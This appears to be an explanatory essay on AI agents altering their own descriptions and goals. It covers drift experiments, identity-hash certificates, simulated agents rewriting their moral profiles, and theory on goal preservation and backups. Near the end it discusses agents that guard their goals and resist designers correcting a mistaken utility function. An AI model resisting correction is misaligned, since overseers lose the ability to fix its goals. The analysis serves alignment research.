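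Restoring an agent's old description may not undo the effects of changing it. Suppose Ruth's agent rewrites its description from "careful" to "quick" and spends three weeks storing notes about how much customers like quick answers. If Ruth then restores the old description, the notes remain, and the longer she waits, the more of them accumulate. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem and concludes that people need to review an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes.

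To test the idea, Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a description that emphasised caution and uncertainty, and then an edited version that emphasised short, decisive answers. In some conditions, the agent also had memories of conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. The agent then advised on five risky decisions, such as whether to approve an odd-looking payment. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

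| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original description | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description and memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the agent's decisiveness score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after Tallam restored the description. The agent had the same description in the first and last rows but behaved very differently, which suggests that the description is not its whole identity. Tallam compares this to an identity whose parts are all present but no longer act together.

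The result doesn't yet show a ratchet, however. One of the training messages asked the agent to remember that the team would rather have a fast first answer than a complete one, so the agent may just be doing what its users want. Tallam also didn't test an agent that received the same messages while it still had its original description. If that agent had also become decisive, the temporary edit would have made no difference. The experiment was small, with one family of models and five tasks, and it used another model as the judge.

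A later pilot used ten tasks, two inexpensive models (GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) and measures of distance between texts instead of a judge. On average, the restored agents' answers were 78% and 80% as far in meaning from the original agents' answers as were those of the agents with both the edit and the memories. Tallam cautions that this could reflect either the memories or a general sensitivity to anything extra in the context.

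The second explanation is hard to exclude because the memories were 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam had written beforehand. A never-edited agent given those 50 items would have received the same input as the restored agent. The answer lengths also fit this explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,726 characters on average with the original description, 1,530 with the edited one and no memories, and 1,143 with the original restored and the memories kept. The short examples seem to have shortened its answers more than the edit did. Tallam plans a larger study with conditions meant to separate these effects.

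### An identity certificate

If restoring one file doesn't restore an agent, an auditor needs to know exactly what a claim of unchanged identity covers. In *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) specify this precisely for robots in places such as hospitals and warehouses. They list the features that define a robot in a manifest with seven fields, one of which represents its registered capabilities. They then use SHA-256, a standard method, to compute a short string called a hash from the manifest. Changing even one character of the manifest will almost certainly produce a different hash.

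The robot's memory lies outside the manifest and consists of a log of events and a table of facts that a fixed procedure derives from the log. For example, if the robot has gripped a glass cup successfully twelve times with a force of 25 newtons and never with less, the procedure records 25 newtons as the recommended force. Qin and colleagues prove that updating the table can't alter the hash, because the procedure writes only to the table, which isn't part of the hash's input. In a test, the hash stayed the same after two rounds of learning and changed when they altered the capabilities field.

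The robot's behavior can change a great deal while its certificate stays the same. In a simulation of 1,000 decisions, a robot without the derived facts attempted every grasp and failed about 498 times. With them, it learned to leave one kind of object alone, so it attempted only about 544 grasps and failed about 110 times. Its successful grasps also fell, from about 500 to about 435. Qin and colleagues call such a robot operationally changed but not identity-changed. They accept that its behavior may drift as facts accumulate over years, and they advise operators to watch for this. They also assume that the log is accurate, because someone who could add false events could teach the robot bad habits without affecting its certificate.

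Besides permitting some changes that matter, the certificate flags some that don't. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in the manifest changes its hash, even though every condition in it may still be true.

Even for the seven fields, the certificate reveals a change but doesn't prevent it, because computing a hash doesn't lock the file. An auditor who compares today's hash with last month's can see that the manifest has changed, but by then the robot may have been using the new one for weeks. The hash alone also doesn't show which field changed.

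A hash can help enforce a limit if another system acts on it. Ruth's payment system could check the hash of the agent's identity file before each refund and reject the refund if the hash didn't match the expected one. The agent could still rewrite the file, but it couldn't issue refunds afterward. This works only if the agent can't also change the expected hash.

### Agents that edit their own profiles

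In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they can revise their own descriptions. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where agents died if they ran out of water. Each agent had a profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and it could edit one copy of this profile while a second copy stayed fixed. The starting characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless.

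An agent could edit its profile only during a reflection. It rated each new memory from 1 to 10 for importance, and a reflection began when the total reached a set threshold. The agent then saw both copies of its profile, along with some important memories, and decided whether to revise the second copy.

In nine runs of up to 300 time steps, Ng and colleagues counted 111 added moral boundaries, 27 of which (24%) concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, called Hale, revised its profile five times in one run without completing a trade, and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception".

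The simulation didn't enforce these sentences, even though they look like commitments. An agent that had vowed not to attack its neighbours could still attack them, and it could delete the boundary at its next reflection, so none of the 111 additions was a binding move. Ng and colleagues also didn't test whether the new sentences predicted what the agents did later.

The threshold, by contrast, did limit the agents, because they couldn't edit their profiles until they had stored enough memories, much as a notice period on an account delays a withdrawal. A separate study varied the threshold over 40 time steps.

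| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average time of first revision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

Only 8 of these 75 agents changed their profiles. A higher threshold gave them fewer chances to revise, and many died before they could, so the low number isn't evidence that they valued their original identities.

The content of the revisions is harder to interpret. In one of the runs in which agents used up water most slowly, the ruthless agents added nine more boundaries than they removed, but by Ng and colleagues' classification, the net gain in boundaries that protected others was only one, so the additions may not mean that the agents were becoming kinder. One person decided some of the classifications. The model's training may also have pulled ruthless characters towards moral language, and showing an agent its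 old and new profiles side by side may have suggested that it ought to have changed. Ng and colleagues haven't yet run versions without the characters or without showing the original profile.

### Whether an agent would change its goals

The agents in the desert revised their profiles because the scaffold prompted them to decide whether they wanted to. Theorists have asked what a fully rational agent would do if it could rewrite its own goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the numerical scales by which they compare outcomes. A later self with different goals would do less to achieve the agent's present ones, so those present goals give the agent a reason not to create it.

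In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed that whether an agent would replace its own utility function depends on how it evaluates the future. They imagine a chess program whose goal is to win. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1, the highest score, whatever happens on the board.

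Suppose a win is worth 1 and the program wins 60% of its games. Each later game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady value per game adds up to ten times that value. If the program replaced its goal with one that rates all moves equally, it would win, say, 10% of its games.

| How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| By the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | replaces it |
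| By its present goal, assuming it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| By its present goal, predicting how it will really play | 6 | 1 | keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. The hedonistic agent has a reason to abandon its goal. The ignorant agent might do so by accident, because it doesn't see that the change will affect its play. They prove that if the realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal for that goal in the situations it actually reaches. This holds even if it can make any modification at any time. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

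The realistic agent could use the bug at every move, so it keeps its goal by preference. It has made no binding move and doesn't need one, because the proof's assumptions rule out the reasons Ulysses and the baker had for binding themselves. Its discounting satisfies Strotz's condition, so it doesn't change its mind merely because time passes. Everitt and colleagues also assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on its self-modifications, so nobody can respond to those modifications.

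An agent may have a reason to change its goals if others can respond to the change. Suppose Bennett's player *a* can rewrite its utility function so that exploiting *b* is worth 0, and *b* can read the new function. Player *b* will then trust *a*, and *a* will get 1 by cooperating instead of nothing. So *a* should make the change even by its old goals. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a similar case, in which criminal systems accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid imprisonment.

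Goal preservation would then help the new goal last, because a realistic *a* that has the goal does not want to change back. The option to exploit *b* remains, and only *a*'s preference has changed, as when someone learns to cook so that restaurants tempt them less. For *b*, this could be as good as a binding move, but only if *b* can read *a*'s goals and knows that *a* will act on them. An agent built on a language model has no single function that *b* could read. The nearest thing is its identity file, and Tallam's first experiment shows how far an agent's behavior can depart from such a file.

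### Copies and backups

A software agent can also have several later selves at once. Suppose Ruth runs two copies of her agent, and one lowers its refund limit to £50. The other still has a limit of £100, so a customer who can't get £80 from the first can try the second. If the limit is set in a payment system that both copies use, it applies to both. Any copies Ruth later makes of the first agent inherit the lower limit if the setting is copied too.

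Copies of an agent may start with the same goals but diverge later. Self-Aware Systems predicts that a system with many copies will still protect itself, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs. The same uncertainty applies to promises, so a customer who has checked one copy's limit can count on the other copy having it only if the same mechanism enforces it on both.

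Backups create a more basic problem because they let an operator undo a deletion. Suppose *a* is a software agent whose operator keeps the profits. The agent pays 0.3 to delete its exploit action, and *b* sees this and hands over the money. The operator can now pay *s* to restore yesterday's version, which still has the exploit action. Cooperating leaves the operator with 0.7, while restoring and exploiting leaves 1.7 − *s*, so the operator will restore the old version if *s* is less than 1. That cost may be low, since a backup may take only a few minutes to restore. If *b* knows about the backup, *b* should refuse to trust the agent, even though the agent deleted the action sincerely and *b* saw the deletion.

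A binding move is only as strong as the easiest way to undo it, and the operator can undo any change the agent makes to itself by restoring a backup. The agent can get around this by changing something the backup doesn't contain. For example, if it puts money in a bank account that neither it nor the operator can empty alone, restoring yesterday's version of the agent won't bring back its option to spend the money on its own.

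The partial restoration in Tallam's experiment restored the agent's description but kept its memory. Tallam notes that clearing the memory as well would give the model exactly the same input as an agent that had never changed. That complete restoration would remove the unwanted habits and any promises the agent had stored, but it would not undo refunds the agent had already paid or emails it had already sent.

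Whether an agent behaves differently because someone can reset it is a separate question. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, considers software clones of particular people and asks whether a judge could tell the clone from the original. He offers a conjecture that depends on four conditions:

- The agent has information about whether someone can save, copy or reset it, and this affects its behaviour.
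- Events have lasting consequences for its goals, resources or commitments, and it takes them into account.
- The judges deal with it over a long period and look for signs that it has something to lose, such as caution or care about its past promises.
- Nothing can cheaply and reliably imitate those signs without meeting the first two conditions.

Brunet expects that, under these conditions, being resettable will tend to make the agent easier to tell apart from a person over time. A person who breaks a promise has to live with the result, but an agent that can act on the knowledge that its mistakes are reversible has less reason to be careful. He expects no such difference in short conversations.

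Brunet once called a stronger version of this a theorem, but withdrew it because an unused backup that the agent doesn't know about can't affect what it does. He now proposes an experiment that separates the agent's belief about resets from the operator's actual power to reset it. The distinction matters for commitments too, because an agent that wrongly believed it was irreplaceable might take great care over its promises while its operator could still undo them all in a minute. A customer should therefore ask about the agent's beliefs to judge how careful it will be, and about the backups to judge whether it can make a binding move.

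### When a fixed condition is mistaken

Enforcing a condition makes an agent more predictable, which is a disadvantage if the condition is wrong. Suppose each condition independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 14% with three fixed conditions and about 40% with ten. The ten-setting agent can still adapt in 128 ways when three settings are fixed, but it can't adapt at all when all ten are fixed, even though it is then more likely to need to.

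Whether an agent should lock a particular setting depends on what can go wrong if it does and if it doesn't. Suppose an unlocked setting has a 20% chance of drifting in a harmful way, for a loss of 10. Suppose also that locking in a mistaken setting causes a loss of 30, because the agent loses the flexibility to correct it. Leaving the setting unlocked then has an expected loss of 2. Locking it has an expected loss of 1.5 if the chance of a mistake is 5%, and 3 if it is 10%.

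A mistake causes a much smaller loss if someone other than the agent can correct it. If Ruth can change the setting and a mistake causes a loss of 4 before she notices, the expected loss is only 0.4 even when the chance of a mistake is 10%. This favours limits that Ruth can change but the agent cannot.

An agent that guards its own goals may not allow such corrections. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers get the initial utility function wrong and later want to change it, a realistic agent will resist, because the change looks harmful when judged by its current goal. They don't prove this, because in their model only the agent itself can change its goals, but it follows from the same reasoning that leads an agent to protect a good goal from accidents. They add that if designers mean the agent to refine its goal as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer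 learns. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the result it expects.

A rule that might be mistaken is better placed in the payment system than in the agent's own goals. The payment system has no goals to protect, so Ruth can raise its limit whenever she likes. If a manufacturer recalls a £300 lamp, she can raise the limit that afternoon and let the agent refund everyone who bought one.

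Ruth's power to change the rule is less welcome when the rule is meant to protect other people from her. A customer who pays a deposit for a lamp may want a guarantee that neither Ruth nor her agent can spend the money before the lamp ships. A bank could hold the deposit and release it only on proof of delivery. But if the manufacturer went bankrupt and the lamp never shipped, Ruth couldn't return the money herself, and the customer would have to wait for the bank to agree.
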